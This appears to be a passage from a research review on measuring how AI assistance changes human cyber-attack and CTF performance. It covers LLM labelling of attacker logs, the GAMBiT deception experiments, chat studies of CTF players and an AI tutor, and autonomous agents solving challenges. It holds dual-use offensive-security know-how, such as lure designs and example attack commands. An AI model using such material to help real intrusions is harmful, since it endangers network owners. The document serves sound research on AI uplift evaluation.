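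Researchers have applied the same idea to attackers. *Quantifying Loss Aversion in Cyber Adversaries via LLM Analysis* (Hans, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to divide the written notes of 17 attackers into actions with start and end points, but it reports no measure of agreement with human coders. *Security Logs to ATT&CK Insights* (Hans, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) used a model to group the alerts from a network monitor. The model keeps a running summary of the current action and decides whether each new alert continues it or starts another. When the model identified a type of attack activity from the alerts, the attacker's notes usually supported it, but it missed many activities that take place inside a single machine. Another model had labelled the notes, so this comparison measures agreement between models, not agreement with people.

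Giving each command a short label is easier. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on honeypots (decoy machines that record their attackers), describes a specially trained language model that labelled the broad aim of each command with over 90% accuracy. GPT-4 was 72% accurate at the harder task of naming the specific attack technique.

Accuracy can look high just because one label is very common. Many studies therefore report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Kappa is (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>), where p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a person and a model each call 80% of episodes productive and 20% dead ends. By chance they would agree on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is 0.16/0.32, or only 0.5.

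Recent models do better than that on short items. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), three people checked how a model had labeled the purpose of 5,306 terminal actions by AI agents, and kappa ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. In *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026), Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label students' messages to an AI tutor in a security course. Its kappa with the human consensus was 0.82, close to the 0.84 between the two human coders. The model's score may be slightly too high, because the researchers revised their instructions to it over eight rounds and drew every test sample from the same 1,500 messages.

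Even perfect agreement with people would not prove that a label is right. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested labels directly, using records of AI agents that had failed at programming tasks. Language models read each record and marked the agent's first mistake. The researchers then restarted the agent many times from just before and just after the marked step to see whether its chance of success dropped. They found no drop for 66% of the labels. A human annotator did only somewhat better, with no drop for 5 of the 10 labels tested. The models also marked mistakes in runs that had succeeded.

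Researchers can't test where a trial participant went wrong by restarting them from an earlier point, because the participant would remember what came next. They can ask the model to propose episodes and links instead of asking it when things went wrong. A person can then check each link by seeing whether the file or password reappears in a later command.

Labelling errors, like missed routes, are most harmful when they differ between the arms. Suppose 30% of episodes are dead ends in both arms, and the labelling model wrongly flags 10% of the productive episodes in each. In the control arm, it catches 80% of the real dead ends, so it reports 31%. In the AI arm, it catches only 60%, perhaps because commands written by an assistant look tidy and purposeful, so it reports 25%. The AI would seem to have reduced dead ends by 6 percentage points when it had no effect. To detect this, people who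 don't know which arm each episode came from should label a random sample from both arms, and whoever writes the labelling model's instructions should not see that sample until the instructions are final.

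## Recording professional attackers for two days

The previous section covered ways to infer what people were trying to do from the commands they entered. In GAMBiT's three experiments, which ran between July 2024 and March 2025, researchers also asked the attackers every hour what they were trying to do. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded the project through ReSCIND, a programme on how defenders could exploit attackers' psychological biases. The experiments produced an unusually complete record of skilled people attacking a network, though they did not test AI assistance.

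Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* that 238 people expressed interest in the second and third experiments, 73 passed the skills test and 42 completed both days. That total puts 22 people in the third experiment. IARPA's *ReSCIND Data Sets* also gives 22, but the article describing the data counts 20.

| Experiment | Dates | Participants | Lures | Data |
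| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | July to September 2024 | 19 | yes | 722.8 GB |
| Second | November 2024 to January 2025 | 20 | no | 2.1 TB |
| Third | February to March 2025 | 20 or 22 | yes, revised | 2.8 TB |

The lures were misleading files, accounts and commands that tempted attackers into useless work. The second experiment had no lures and served as the control.

### The synchronised record

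Each participant attacked a separate copy of the network, starting from an identical machine with Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with attack tools. The broad instructions were to get in, map the network and copy out valuable files. Participants received new objectives every four hours, and some address ranges were off limits.

A keylogger on the starting machine saved every keystroke and any text participants copied to the clipboard, and the Bash and Zsh shells saved timestamped command histories. Other sensors captured packets, and Suricata, an intrusion-detection program, raised an alert whenever traffic matched one of its rules. Participants kept notes on what they found and why they took each step. Every hour, they also reported which techniques they had intended to use and which they had used. IARPA's *ReSCIND Performer HSR Dataset Cover Sheet* for the third experiment lists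 six more hourly questions on reasoning and five on mood.

Beltz and colleagues synchronised all these records to one time server, so an analyst can merge them into a single timeline. The extract below is invented, but GAMBiT recorded every kind of data it shows.

| Time | Source | Entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13:02:10 | notes | found some administrator accounts, will try them |
| 13:02:41 | clipboard | a password copied from a text file |
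| 13:02:55 | shell history | `ssh it-adm@10.1.3.7` |
| 13:02:56 | packets | encrypted connection to 10.1.3.7 |
| 13:03:20 | Suricata | alert for repeated login attempts |
| 14:00:00 | hourly form | intended to gain administrator rights, used found passwords |

A command log would contain only the third line. It would show a login attempt but not where the password came from, how often the participant tried it or what they hoped to gain.

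### One command, several plans

The `ssh` command in the extract could be part of at least three plans. The participant may be testing whether a password works, moving to a new machine, or returning to one they already control. If the login fails, a participant who was testing the password still has an answer, but one who was trying to move to a new machine has failed.

This problem is common in real attacks. *LogPrécis* (2023) analysed logs of attackers' shell commands and found that most of the frequent commands served several goals. Attackers used `echo` (which prints text, often into a file) and `rm` (which deletes files) for different purposes depending on the surrounding commands. A few commands served only one goal. For example, attackers used `grep`, which searches text, only when exploring.

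Sometimes the rest of the line resolves the ambiguity. In *Studying Personality and Attacker Behavior in a Deceptive Multi-Stage Capture-the-Flag Environment*, Alasiri and Hasan recorded 20 cybersecurity students recruited through courses at Arizona State University. Their program labelled a `curl` command as exploration if it only fetched a web page, and as an attack if it sent database code to the login form. But no amount of detail in the `ssh` line above would show which of the three plans the attacker was following.

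Asking people also reveals plans that leave no trace. If a participant intended to steal passwords but reports only having scanned the network, the plan may have failed early or the participant may have changed their mind. But people may misremember what they planned and did over an hour, and they may make their choices sound more deliberate than they were. Beltz and colleagues also warn that participants may have differed in how promptly and fully they answered.

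### Mapping commands to ATT&CK

The hourly forms used terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do, maintained by the US research organisation MITRE. It groups specific methods, called techniques, under broader goals, called tactics. For example, "lateral movement" is the tactic of getting from one machine to another, and logging in with a stolen password is one technique for it. Researchers can use the catalogue to compare people who used different tools, because a port scan gets the same label whether it came from `nmap` or a home-made script.

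In *Battle Ground*, Savin, Asseri and colleagues (2023) built a tool called Pathfinder for labelling commands by hand. It displays the commands in a spreadsheet next to the ATT&CK catalogue, and an expert moves through both and presses the space bar to attach a label. Language models are faster but less dependable. *SoK* cites a study of labels for intrusion-detection rules in which older machine-learning methods were consistently more accurate than language models. It also cites a warning that mapping behaviour to ATT&CK is subjective.

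Any method that reads only typed commands can miss the steps a script runs. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) ran a set of standard attack tests, launching each with a single command, and recorded every program that started as a result. Each command led to an average of 24 program executions. In an AI trial, participants who ask an assistant for a script could therefore seem to use fewer techniques than people who type each step, even if both groups do the same things.

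The labels also depend on which record the analyst uses. Hans and colleagues had a language model label the notes of 17 attackers for "persistence", which in ATT&CK means keeping access to a machine, for example by changing how it checks passwords. The model found an average of 14 uses of persistence techniques per attacker, and at least 6 for each. Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, used labels that a model had assigned to Suricata alerts from the second and third experiments, and only 1 of 33 attackers had any alerts labeled as persistence.

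The participants may not have been the same people, but they are very unlikely to have behaved so differently. Most persistence techniques change something inside a machine, where a network sensor can't detect it. When Hans and colleagues compared labels from alerts with labels from notes, the alerts revealed over 90% of early, visible activity such as scanning, but far less of what came later. The alerts also indicated more "collection" (gathering files) than the notes did, perhaps because attackers didn't think it worth writing down. An AI trial should therefore label both arms from the same kind of record, and shouldn't treat a missing label as evidence that someone never tried a technique.

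### Planted dead ends

GAMBiT's designers aimed each lure at a particular bias. The sunk-cost lures, for example, were meant to keep people working on something because they had already put effort into it.

Beltz and colleagues give figures for the five lures that participants met most often. The percentages they report imply a group of 19 people.

| Lure | Encountered it | Interacted with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
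| Password-protected decoy | 18 | 10 |
| Notes offering login details as a shortcut | 17 | 12 |
| Command that secretly closes the session | 14 | 8 |
| Accounts with misleading administrator names | 13 | 9 |
| Files with conspicuous names | 10 | 6 |

The accounts in the fourth row had names ending in "-adm" and belonged to a group that normally has administrator rights, but the designers had removed those rights in a separate settings file. A program then searched the logs for each participant's reaction. It counted the reaction as rational checking if the participant ran `sudo -l`, which lists a user's rights, and as biased if they immediately tried to log in to one of the accounts.

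That rule is debatable, because trying an account takes seconds and gives a clear answer, so a single attempt may be the quickest way to check it. Ten attempts on the same account would be much better evidence of bias. The designers treated hasty logins as risky because a defender might notice them, but nothing happened to participants whom the sensors detected. *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies* (Carney, Hans and colleagues, 2025) points out that failed attacks and time in dead ends carried no real penalty either. People may therefore have persisted longer than they would in a real attack.

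### What the lures changed

To measure distraction, the team counted how many of each participant's commands concerned the 13 machines, of the network's 38, that were on the route to the most valuable files. They assigned each command to the machine the participant had most recently named. If someone scans machine 4, reads a manual page, lists a folder and then scans machine 9, the first three commands count towards machine 4.

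Without lures, 67.8% of commands concerned machines on the route, compared with 49.5% with the revised lures of the third experiment (p = 0.003). The 18-point difference is large, at about 0.95 standard deviations. But the histories cover only the starting machine, so someone who broke into a target and typed 50 commands there might add only one `ssh` line to the count. The measure therefore reflects where people directed their attacks from outside the targets better than it reflects all their work.

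Participants without lures also got further into the network, but the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.0495). Most participants in all three experiments never got past the second of twelve ranks, so there was little variation in progress to explain.

On one early machine, the group with lures set off more Suricata alerts (p = 0.038), which the team takes as a sign that the lures made attackers easier to detect. But the third experiment also used an expanded set of Suricata rules, so some of the extra alerts may have come from the new rules unless the team applied the same rules to both experiments' traffic.

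The effects of individual lures were harder to find. The misleading account names did not significantly change how often participants used administrator accounts or how soon they first tried to gain higher privileges. The command that closed the session did not lead to noticeably more `ssh` logins. Participants met several lures on the same machines, which makes it difficult to separate the effects of each lure.

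The experiments also ran one after another, so differences between their results could also reflect anything else that changed between November and March. An AI trial can avoid this by randomly assigning people to arms that run during the same weeks.

### Persistence and choice of tactics

Researchers later tested whether personality could explain the attackers' choices. Hans and colleagues expected cautious people to put more effort into keeping access they had already gained. Attackers who scored lower on a risk-taking questionnaire did use more persistence techniques, but the correlation was moderate and not statistically significant (r = −0.43, p = 0.065). In a regression that included other traits and skill level, the effect of risk-taking was significant (p = 0.045), but the model as a whole was not (p = 0.13).

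Kim and colleagues counted 1,964 uses of ATT&CK categories by 33 attackers, and 71% of those uses were reconnaissance. Neither the lures (p = 0.19) nor the participants' skill group (p = 0.58) significantly predicted how much people used the techniques, but their questionnaire scores apparently did. For instance, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of reflective thinking used lateral movement 2.3 times as much, relative to reconnaissance.

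These effects are less certain than the published p-values suggest. The analysis used a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean, but the variance was 3.64 times as large as the model assumes. This makes the standard errors too small, although Kim and colleagues write that it makes their tests of individual effects more conservative. The usual correction multiplies each standard error by the square root of 3.64, or about 1.9. The p-value for lateral movement would then rise from below 0.001 to about 0.07, and none of the 12 individual effects would remain significant, though the overall tests for two of the four questionnaires would.

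Carney and colleagues, who also worked on GAMBiT, tried to infer biases directly from behaviour. They applied a model of loss aversion and a model of ambiguity aversion to 1,583 observations from 29 participants. The loss aversion model never gave a probability above 50% for any participant, and the team describes the settings of the ambiguity aversion model as largely exploratory. Even with a detailed record of behaviour, researchers still need an independent way to check what participants were thinking.

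### Smaller experiments

The same IARPA programme ran PsyberQuest, a CTF with four shorter challenges, in March and April 2025 and recorded 26 participants. According to IARPA's *ReSCIND Performer HSR Dataset Cover Sheet* (2025) for that exercise, the data takes up 1.3 terabytes, or 50 gigabytes per person. IARPA published it to complement data from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), whose software recorded activity inside the Windows machines. PsyberQuest also saved screen video, which GAMBiT's published data does not include. PsyberQuest's keystroke logs have no timestamps, so they preserve the order of key presses but not the pauses between them. Because the sample was small, the researchers could test few of their hypotheses.

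The Arizona State study was cheaper and in some ways more informative. Its main decoy was an archive that appeared to contain company passwords but was protected by a long random password that nobody could crack in a two-hour session. Of the 20 students, 14 began with the archive and spent a median of 42 minutes on it. Five of those 14 later reached the second level, compared with four of the six who began with a solvable task. Chance could easily produce this difference in such small groups.

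If a student ran the same cracking program with two different word lists, Alasiri and Hasan counted one strategy, used twice. Even so, students who described themselves as persistent unexpectedly entered fewer commands than the others and had more idle time. Measuring persistence by counting retries would have ranked these students too low.

The study also had 18 screen recordings, which showed that most participants used AI tools. Some pasted in whole task descriptions and followed the reply without adapting it. Others asked about a specific command and tested the answer. The recordings also showed that during some quiet periods in the logs, participants were struggling to open the terminal. One author reviewed all the recordings, and nobody checked the labels independently.

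In *Understanding Human Behavior in Cyber Operations*, Savin, Asseri and colleagues tested a much simpler measure, keystroke accuracy, which is the length of the finished command divided by the number of keys pressed to produce it. Someone who types `lss`, deletes the extra letter and enters `ls` has pressed four keys for two characters, so the accuracy is 50%. Accuracy averaged 69.1% in a game between two teams of four. The winning team entered fewer commands and was 4% less accurate.

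One game between two teams can't show that accuracy is unimportant, but there are other reasons not to measure it in an AI trial. The score falls when people press necessary keys such as Shift, and it is meaningless for pasted text, which takes two or three key presses whatever its length. The AI arm would probably paste more, so the scores would differ between the arms regardless of skill.

### What an AI trial could borrow

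The shared clock is the easiest feature to copy, and it places no burden on participants. Full packet capture is harder because it requires so much storage. At the third experiment's rate of about 140 gigabytes per person, a two-day trial with 150 people would produce about 21 terabytes. Researchers don't need the packets to answer most questions about AI assistance, so they could keep only the alerts and a summary of connections.

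Planted dead ends would be more valuable because they would let researchers measure directly whether AI helps people abandon a hopeless approach. An assistant might point out that the archive's password is probably random, or keep suggesting new word lists. Researchers would compare how long each arm spent on the archive, without having to decide afterwards which commands were useless.

Every participant should reach the lure early. GAMBiT's team had to move some of its first lures because few people reached the parts of the network they were in. If AI helped more people reach a lure, the researchers would be comparing a broad group in the AI arm with only the strongest people in the control arm. The lure also shouldn't be in the exercise that measures flags captured, because 42 minutes spent on it would take up about a third of a two-hour session. A separate exercise with one hopeless route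 and one workable route would avoid this. Participants need to know beforehand that an exercise may contain deception, as they did at Arizona State, but the warning may make them give up sooner.

Hourly forms that ask attackers about their intent are the hardest feature to adopt without changing what people do. Filling them in for five minutes an hour takes up 8% of the working time, and stopping to describe a plan may lead someone to improve it. A list of ATT&CK techniques can also remind people of something they hadn't considered. Like any hint, this would probably help the control arm more and make the uplift look smaller. The Arizona State survey included deliberate hints because even doctoral students in the pilot had struggled without direction. Some later participants found it hard to keep up with the survey and the attack at the same time.

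A lighter form could ask two open questions, "What are you trying to do?" and "What will you try if it fails?", and leave the labelling to the researchers. Both arms should get the same form at the same times, even though the AI arm's messages to the assistant may already reveal much of what its participants intend. The researchers could also show participants a recording of their own screen afterwards and ask about particular decisions. This wouldn't interrupt the attack, but participants would already know how each decision turned out, which may change their explanations.

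Long, open-ended attacks are realistic but difficult to compare. *Challenges and Solutions in Using Virtual Testbeds to Study Hacker Cognitive Constraints* (Guarino, Kelle and colleagues, 2025) draws on five experiments by the same team to describe how people need freedom to behave naturally, while researchers need them to reach the same tasks. With 20 people per arm, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.9 standard deviations or more. Most AI trials would do better to spend the money for a second day of recording on more participants. Researchers can also divide the attack into stages and give everyone the access they need to begin each one, so someone who gets stuck on the second machine still provides data about the fifth.

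## Recording conversations with an AI assistant

GAMBiT's researchers interrupted attackers every hour to ask what they were trying to do. People who use an AI assistant volunteer much of this information, because they have to describe a problem to get help with it. If the server keeps both sides of the conversation, researchers can also see what advice people received before typing a command. Two studies, of a 24-hour competition and a semester-long hacking course, recorded such conversations in detail, but they could not measure uplift because neither had a group without AI.

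### The CTFriend competition

Tang and colleagues held their competition on a university campus, and 41 of the 95 entrants joined the study. The 17 challenges were worth 7,700 points in total and were new, so nobody could look up published solutions. Participants answered a survey before the competition and another afterwards.

The assistant, CTFriend, was a chat website that gave access to three of Anthropic's Claude models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5). It could search a library of CTF documents, but it couldn't submit flags. Participants ran the commands it suggested on their own machines and pasted the output back into the chat. The server saved every message, but the researchers did not log what participants did in their shells.

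38 people used the assistant, and their 168 chats contained 2,299 messages. The median chat had 9 messages and the longest had 56. A few people with little AI experience kept one chat open for most of the competition and worked on several challenges in it, although the researchers had told them not to. The researchers therefore divided the chats into episodes, each covering one task, and used episodes rather than chats as the unit of analysis.

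### Turning chats into data

Researchers count what people did by giving each message or episode one or more codes, which are labels such as "delegates the full challenge" or "asks for information". Tang and colleagues took some codes from their survey and from published lists of AI errors and prompting techniques. Their coder then read chats and added codes until 50 consecutive participant messages required no new ones. After refining the definitions on 40 chats, the team fixed the list at 72 codes and subcodes. The work took over 170 hours, or more than four minutes per message.

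One person did all the coding. To check its reliability, that person recoded 50 randomly chosen chats 21 days later without seeing the earlier labels. Positive agreement was 0.74, meaning that if the coder had used a code 100 times in each round, 74 of those uses would have been in the same places. The researchers acknowledge that this check measures only whether the coder was consistent. A coder who always labeled hint requests as delegation would agree perfectly with their own earlier work.

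The tutor study used a language model for most of its coding. Tompkins and colleagues had two people code 4,000 messages independently before GPT-5.2 coded the full set. The model's agreement with people was good overall but lowest (a kappa of 0.73) for requests for a complete solution, which made up only 15 of the 500 test messages. Such requests matter a great deal in a study of reliance on AI, so researchers should add extra examples of rare codes to the test sample.

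In *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026) made a much smaller check. They used GPT-5.2 to label 48 chats from CSAW, a student-run security competition, and two people reviewed 15 of them together. The reviewers agreed with the model on 12, which is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 52% to 96%. They could see the model's labels as they reviewed, which may have influenced them.

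The CSAW teams submitted their own chats as evidence of how they had found each flag. In one case, the AI wrote a program that did most of the calculations but printed a flag that someone had typed into the code. Xi and colleagues rejected the submission because they couldn't tell where the flag came from. Saving chats on a server, as CTFriend did, prevents participants from leaving out or editing messages.

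### Delegation and stated intentions

Before the campus competition, 80% of participants said they would work with the AI by trial and error. Many also expected to ask it to confirm their ideas (63%), refine solutions together with it (61%) or reject some of its suggestions (41%). In the chats, the most common pattern was delegation (38%), where a participant typically pasted in the whole challenge and asked the AI to solve it. Confirming, refining and rejecting averaged 16%.

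Tang and colleagues conclude that people intended to collaborate but delegated instead. That may be true, but the survey percentages are shares of participants, while the chat percentages show how often a typical participant did something. Someone who said they would ask for confirmation, and did so in one task out of six, could have answered truthfully and still have a rate of only 17%. A better survey question would be "In how many of your next ten tasks do you expect to do this?"

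The results also depend on how researchers calculate the rates. Tang and colleagues calculated a rate for each participant and reported the median, so that a few heavy users wouldn't dominate. The median rate for delegation was 38%, but pooling the codes from all participants gives 57% (398 of 693 interaction patterns). Both methods are reasonable, but a trial should choose one in advance.

The paper's abstract says that teams delegated larger tasks as the competition went on. Its appendix says this was true of lower-scoring teams and people with less AI experience, while higher-scoring teams handed whole challenges to the AI early on, then split the remaining ones into smaller tasks. This could be a good strategy, because it quickly reveals which challenges the AI can solve alone. A high rate of delegation in the first hour therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a team is weak.

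### Latency as a sign of reliance

In the survey, most participants said they preferred to understand a command or program fully before running it, but their behavior in the chats seems inconsistent with this. After the AI suggested a command or code, participants took a median of 23 seconds to send back the output. When the AI proposed next steps, those who simply approved them took a median of 14 seconds. Participants rejected commands or code before running them less than 1% of the time.

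Short latencies like these are consistent with people running commands unread, but they don't prove it. At 240 words a minute, a person can read about 90 words in 23 seconds, which is enough for `ls -la /var/www` but far too little for a 60-line program. Researchers should compare the latency with the length of the suggestion. Many chat programs display a reply while the model is still writing it, so a participant may have read the command before the reply was complete.

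The 23 seconds also include the time the command took to run. Here are two invented participants with the same latency:

| Event | Participant C | Participant D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI finishes its reply | 0 s | 0 s |
| participant runs the command | 3 s | 17 s |
| command finishes | 18 s | 18 s |
| participant sends the output | 23 s | 23 s |

C had three seconds to read the command and D had 17, but their chats look identical. A command log would distinguish the two cases because it records when each command started. The delay alone wouldn't show who read the command, though, since an expert may need only three seconds to recognise a familiar one, and D may have spent the time finding the right window.

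Latency is also missing for anyone who didn't report back. A participant might read a suggestion, distrust it and type a better command without telling the AI. The same problem affects the rejection rate, because people can reject a suggestion by ignoring it. Across all participants, the coder recorded 23 explicit rejections and 520 instances of the AI offering commands or code, a rejection rate of about 4%. The figure below 1% is presumably the rate for a typical participant. A command log would also reveal silent rejections, because the suggested commands would be missing from it.

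Planting mistakes would test more directly whether participants copy commands without reading them. In a separate exercise, the assistant could occasionally suggest a harmless command with an obvious error, such as the address of the wrong practice machine. The share of participants who run it unchanged would be a better measure than any latency. As with planted dead ends, participants would need a warning, which may make them more careful than usual.

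### Rabbit holes and repeated requests

The person who wrote the challenges reviewed six of the chats in detail. The reviewer found that people with little security knowledge got stuck in "rabbit holes" on hard challenges. They gave the AI too little information at the start, then kept refining an approach that could not work. Some ended up asking the AI to "give the flag". More knowledgeable players told the AI what they had noticed, such as a server that seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose.

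A rabbit hole is a kind of dead end, and the chat can show how it started, which a command log usually can't. But six chats is a small sample, and because the reviewer knew the solutions, they may have counted some sensible guesses as rabbit holes.

The lowest-scoring teams also tended to repeat their requests for a full solution. Of these requests, 23% were followed by another for the same challenge. Tang and colleagues compare this with playing a slot machine, since each attempt takes little effort and might work. As evidence, they report that this approach succeeded only 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices overall.

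However, the paper's appendix defines the 13% as the share of these repeated requests that occurred in a *failed* task. If the appendix is right, the figure does not show that repetition worked badly. The sample is also small, since the coder found only 210 requests to solve a full challenge among all participants. Even if 23% of them led to a repeat, there would be about 48 repeats, and 13% of those is about six. People may also repeat a request because they don't know what else to try, rather than because they are drawn to gambling.

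### Expertise and the novice who asked questions

Participants who reported more experience with AI succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for those who reported less. They also used recognised prompting techniques more often (66% against 23%). Tang and colleagues conclude that skill in using AI made a large difference.

These results warrant caution for several reasons. Participants rated their own expertise, and AI expertise was measured by the number of security challenges they had solved with AI. Someone who has solved many is probably good at security challenges regardless of their prompting skills. Of the 693 tasks, 212 succeeded, 230 failed, and 30 came close. The success rates leave out the other 221, which ended without showing whether the advice had worked. A command log and the platform events could have settled many of those outcomes.

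The researchers also calculated individual scores from flag submissions, using the chats to confirm that the person who submitted a flag had worked on the challenge. A player who solved a challenge without CTFriend would have had no chat to confirm their work, so this check may have favoured people who used the AI a lot.

User 21 reported no experience in any area of CTFs, and the coder saw signs of low knowledge in 60% of their tasks. User 21 repeatedly asked the AI for information instead of solutions, and used the answers to give it better tasks. They solved several challenges and had the second-highest score of the 12 people with no experience. Afterwards, User 21 said that the AI had enabled them to solve challenges they otherwise could not have solved, and that the main difficulty was not knowing what to ask.

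*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) describes a similar case. An occasional player encountered an unfamiliar restriction on the code an attack could use. The AI identified the type of restriction and suggested a way to encode the code, but it did not produce the flag. In another challenge, an AI confidently gave the wrong route for a ship because it relied on general knowledge instead of the supplied data.

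These cases show that people can use AI to learn during a competition, but not how often they do. User 21 might also have done well with a search engine. A trial could test learning by giving both arms a similar task without AI afterwards.

### The same challenges without people

Tang and colleagues also gave the challenges to autonomous AI agents, which choose and run commands without human help. They tested four agents with each of the three Claude models, allowing up to three attempts per challenge. The best combination, which used Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 points, which would have put it second among the human teams. It took about four hours of running time and cost less than $100. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, scored 4,600 with the same model.

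The researchers infer that human prompting was often the bottleneck. But the agents could also run commands and read the output directly, while people had to copy text back and forth. A fairer test of prompting would give people an assistant that can run commands too. The Claude Code result also comes from the best of six versions of its instructions. Because many of the human players had access to the same models, the comparison provides little evidence about how agents would do against people without AI.

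The paper reports that humans outperformed agents by 10.5 percentage points at reverse engineering (working out how a compiled program works). This figure is the sum of the differences on three challenges, so the average difference is only 3.5 points, which is too small to support a claim that humans are better at this kind of task.

The developers of the best agent then retried the five challenges it had failed, with a person giving it occasional help. Together they solved two more, raising the agent's score to 5,700 and putting it in first place. In one case, the agent had spent its whole budget trying to open a graphical program on a machine with no display. A person told it to study the program's code instead and supplied a file that a firewall had blocked. The help was clearly useful there, but the developers didn't give the agent the same extra attempts without help, so they can't say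 how much of the improvement came from the help.

These results are for models from 2025. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that AI available by April 2026 made attack skills much more widely accessible.

### An AI tutor on a hacking course

Tompkins and colleagues studied a much larger group for longer. In spring 2025, 309 of the 720 students on a security course at Arizona State University agreed to take part. They sent 142,526 messages to an AI tutor while working on 383 CTF-style challenges. The median student sent 353 messages. The tutor used GPT-4o, was instructed to ask guiding questions instead of giving answers, and had no access to the solutions.

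The researchers treated all of a student's messages about one challenge as a single conversation, which gave 25,261 conversations. The tutor attached the student's most recently saved file and recent terminal contents, including output, to each message. Nelson, Doupé and Shoshitaishvili (2025) explain in *SENSAI* how the tutor collects this material. Students work in Linux containers on the platform's servers, where one program copies everything printed in the terminal and another detects changes to files.

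This is a more complete record than CTFriend's, because researchers can see what a student had tried before asking. But the snapshots were taken only when students sent messages, so the conversation data contains nothing about periods when a student worked without asking anything.

Nelson and colleagues used the snapshots to check whether a student's terminal or files had changed between messages. Among students with changes before every message, the median time from the last message to solving the challenge was 3 minutes and 55 seconds. Among students with no terminal or file activity, it was 7 minutes and 20 seconds. The researchers suggest that the tutor gave better advice when it could see what students were doing. Another explanation is that students who try something between questions are already closer to a solution. Either way, the measure is useful for a trial because it distinguishes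 people who act on advice from those who just ask again, without anyone having to interpret the text.

### Conversation styles and completion

Tompkins and colleagues sorted the messages into seven groups:

| Purpose of the message | Share |
| --- | --- |
| check or fix something | 34.7% |
| provide information, such as pasted output | 21.8% |
| ask how to implement a step | 17.2% |
| ask for direction when stuck | 13.3% |
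| understand a concept or the challenge | 7.8% |
| request a complete solution | 3.5% |
| other | 1.7% |

Requests for solutions made up 3.5% of messages, but about 19% of conversations with at least four messages contained a request for a complete solution. Such requests seem rare compared with the delegation in the CTFriend chats, though a single one can change a whole conversation. The tutor usually refused them, which probably discouraged students from asking. Researchers who give participants an ordinary assistant should expect more delegation.

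Slightly more than half of the conversations had three messages or fewer, and the researchers called these Short. They used a mixture hidden Markov model for the rest. The model assumes that a student has an unseen goal at each point, such as fixing an error, and that this goal affects the kind of message they send and their next goal. It sorts conversations into groups with similar patterns of goals.

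The model sorted the conversations into two groups, Reactive and Proactive. In Reactive conversations, students tended to start confused, paste in code or errors, and wait for the tutor to find the problem. One student working on a firewall sent a series of messages that were mostly pasted commands and complaints that nothing had happened. In Proactive conversations, students asked more specific questions and moved between fixing errors, implementing steps and checking their understanding.

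These two styles may be less distinct than their names suggest. The researchers tried models with two, three and four groups, and two fitted best. They did not try a one-group model, so they didn't test whether long conversations form separate groups. For a quarter of the long conversations, neither group's probability reached 70% in the model.

| Style | Share of conversations | Challenge completed |
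| --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 53.7% | 94.6% |
| Proactive | 22.5% | 90.7% |
| Reactive | 23.8% | 87.5% |

The gap between Proactive and Reactive conversations grew from less than one percentage point in the first module to 14.3 points in the last. The difference wasn't statistically significant within any of the nine modules, but it was significant when the researchers averaged across them (p = 0.008).

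### Safeguards against confounding

Better students may be more likely to ask specific questions, so Tompkins and colleagues compared each student's Proactive conversations with the same student's Reactive ones. The Proactive ones were about 1.3 percentage points more likely to end in a completed challenge (p = 0.032). The overall difference was 3.2 points, so some of it probably reflects which students used each style.

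The researchers checked several other explanations for the results. Neither prior security knowledge nor how often students used AI elsewhere significantly predicted completion. The participants' median completion rates differed from those of the whole course by at most 4.8 points in any module. In a sample of 379 conversations, the tutor's last message gave away the solution in only 14.5%, so leaked answers probably don't explain the results.

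None of these checks rules out that difficulty causes the style. Even a good student may start pasting errors when an attempt is going badly. Because the model classified each conversation from up to 22 messages, it could have used messages sent after a student was already failing. Researchers could reduce this problem by classifying conversations from the first three messages only and by comparing students on the same challenge. The same problem affects Short conversations, since a student who solves a challenge quickly has no reason to keep talking.

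Chat logs can also miss conversations. More than half of the surveyed students (57%) stopped using the tutor or used it less during the semester, most often because it was bad at the harder challenges. One said they had switched to ChatGPT, although the course rules banned other AI tools. The chat record therefore became less complete as the work became harder. Students who used the tutor more did not get significantly better grades, but this wasn't a randomised comparison either. Estimating the tutor's causal effect would require a randomised trial, like that of Aguirre and colleagues.

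### Joining chats to command logs

To find out what people did with an AI's advice, researchers have to connect each reply to the commands that followed. They need five things in the records:

- a participant number that is the same in the chat and the command log, with one sandbox per person
- a number for each prompt and its reply, so that analysts can tell repeated or edited prompts apart
- the times when each reply began and finished
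- the full text of each reply and the version of the model that wrote it
- a shared clock for the chat server and every machine in the sandbox

If the assistant can run commands itself, the log must also show whether the person or the AI ran each one. The privacy precautions for publishing prompts apply to the joined record too.

A program can then extract every command from the AI's replies and remove differences that don't matter, such as extra spaces. For each command the participant ran, it finds the most similar command in the replies that participant had already received. One simple measure of similarity divides the edit distance by the length of the longer command and subtracts the result from 1, so identical commands score 1.

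In this invented example, a participant needs to read a web page called "backup" on a practice machine.

| Time | Record | Entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14:02:05 | prompt 41 | asks how to read the backup page on 10.0.0.5 |
| 14:02:14 | reply 41 ends | suggests `nmap -sV 10.0.0.5`, then `curl http://10.0.0.5/backup` |
| 14:02:20 | command log | `nmap -sV 10.0.0.5` |
| 14:02:51 | command log | `curl http://10.0.0.5:8080/backup` |
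| 14:03:02 | prompt 42 | pastes the page and asks what it means |

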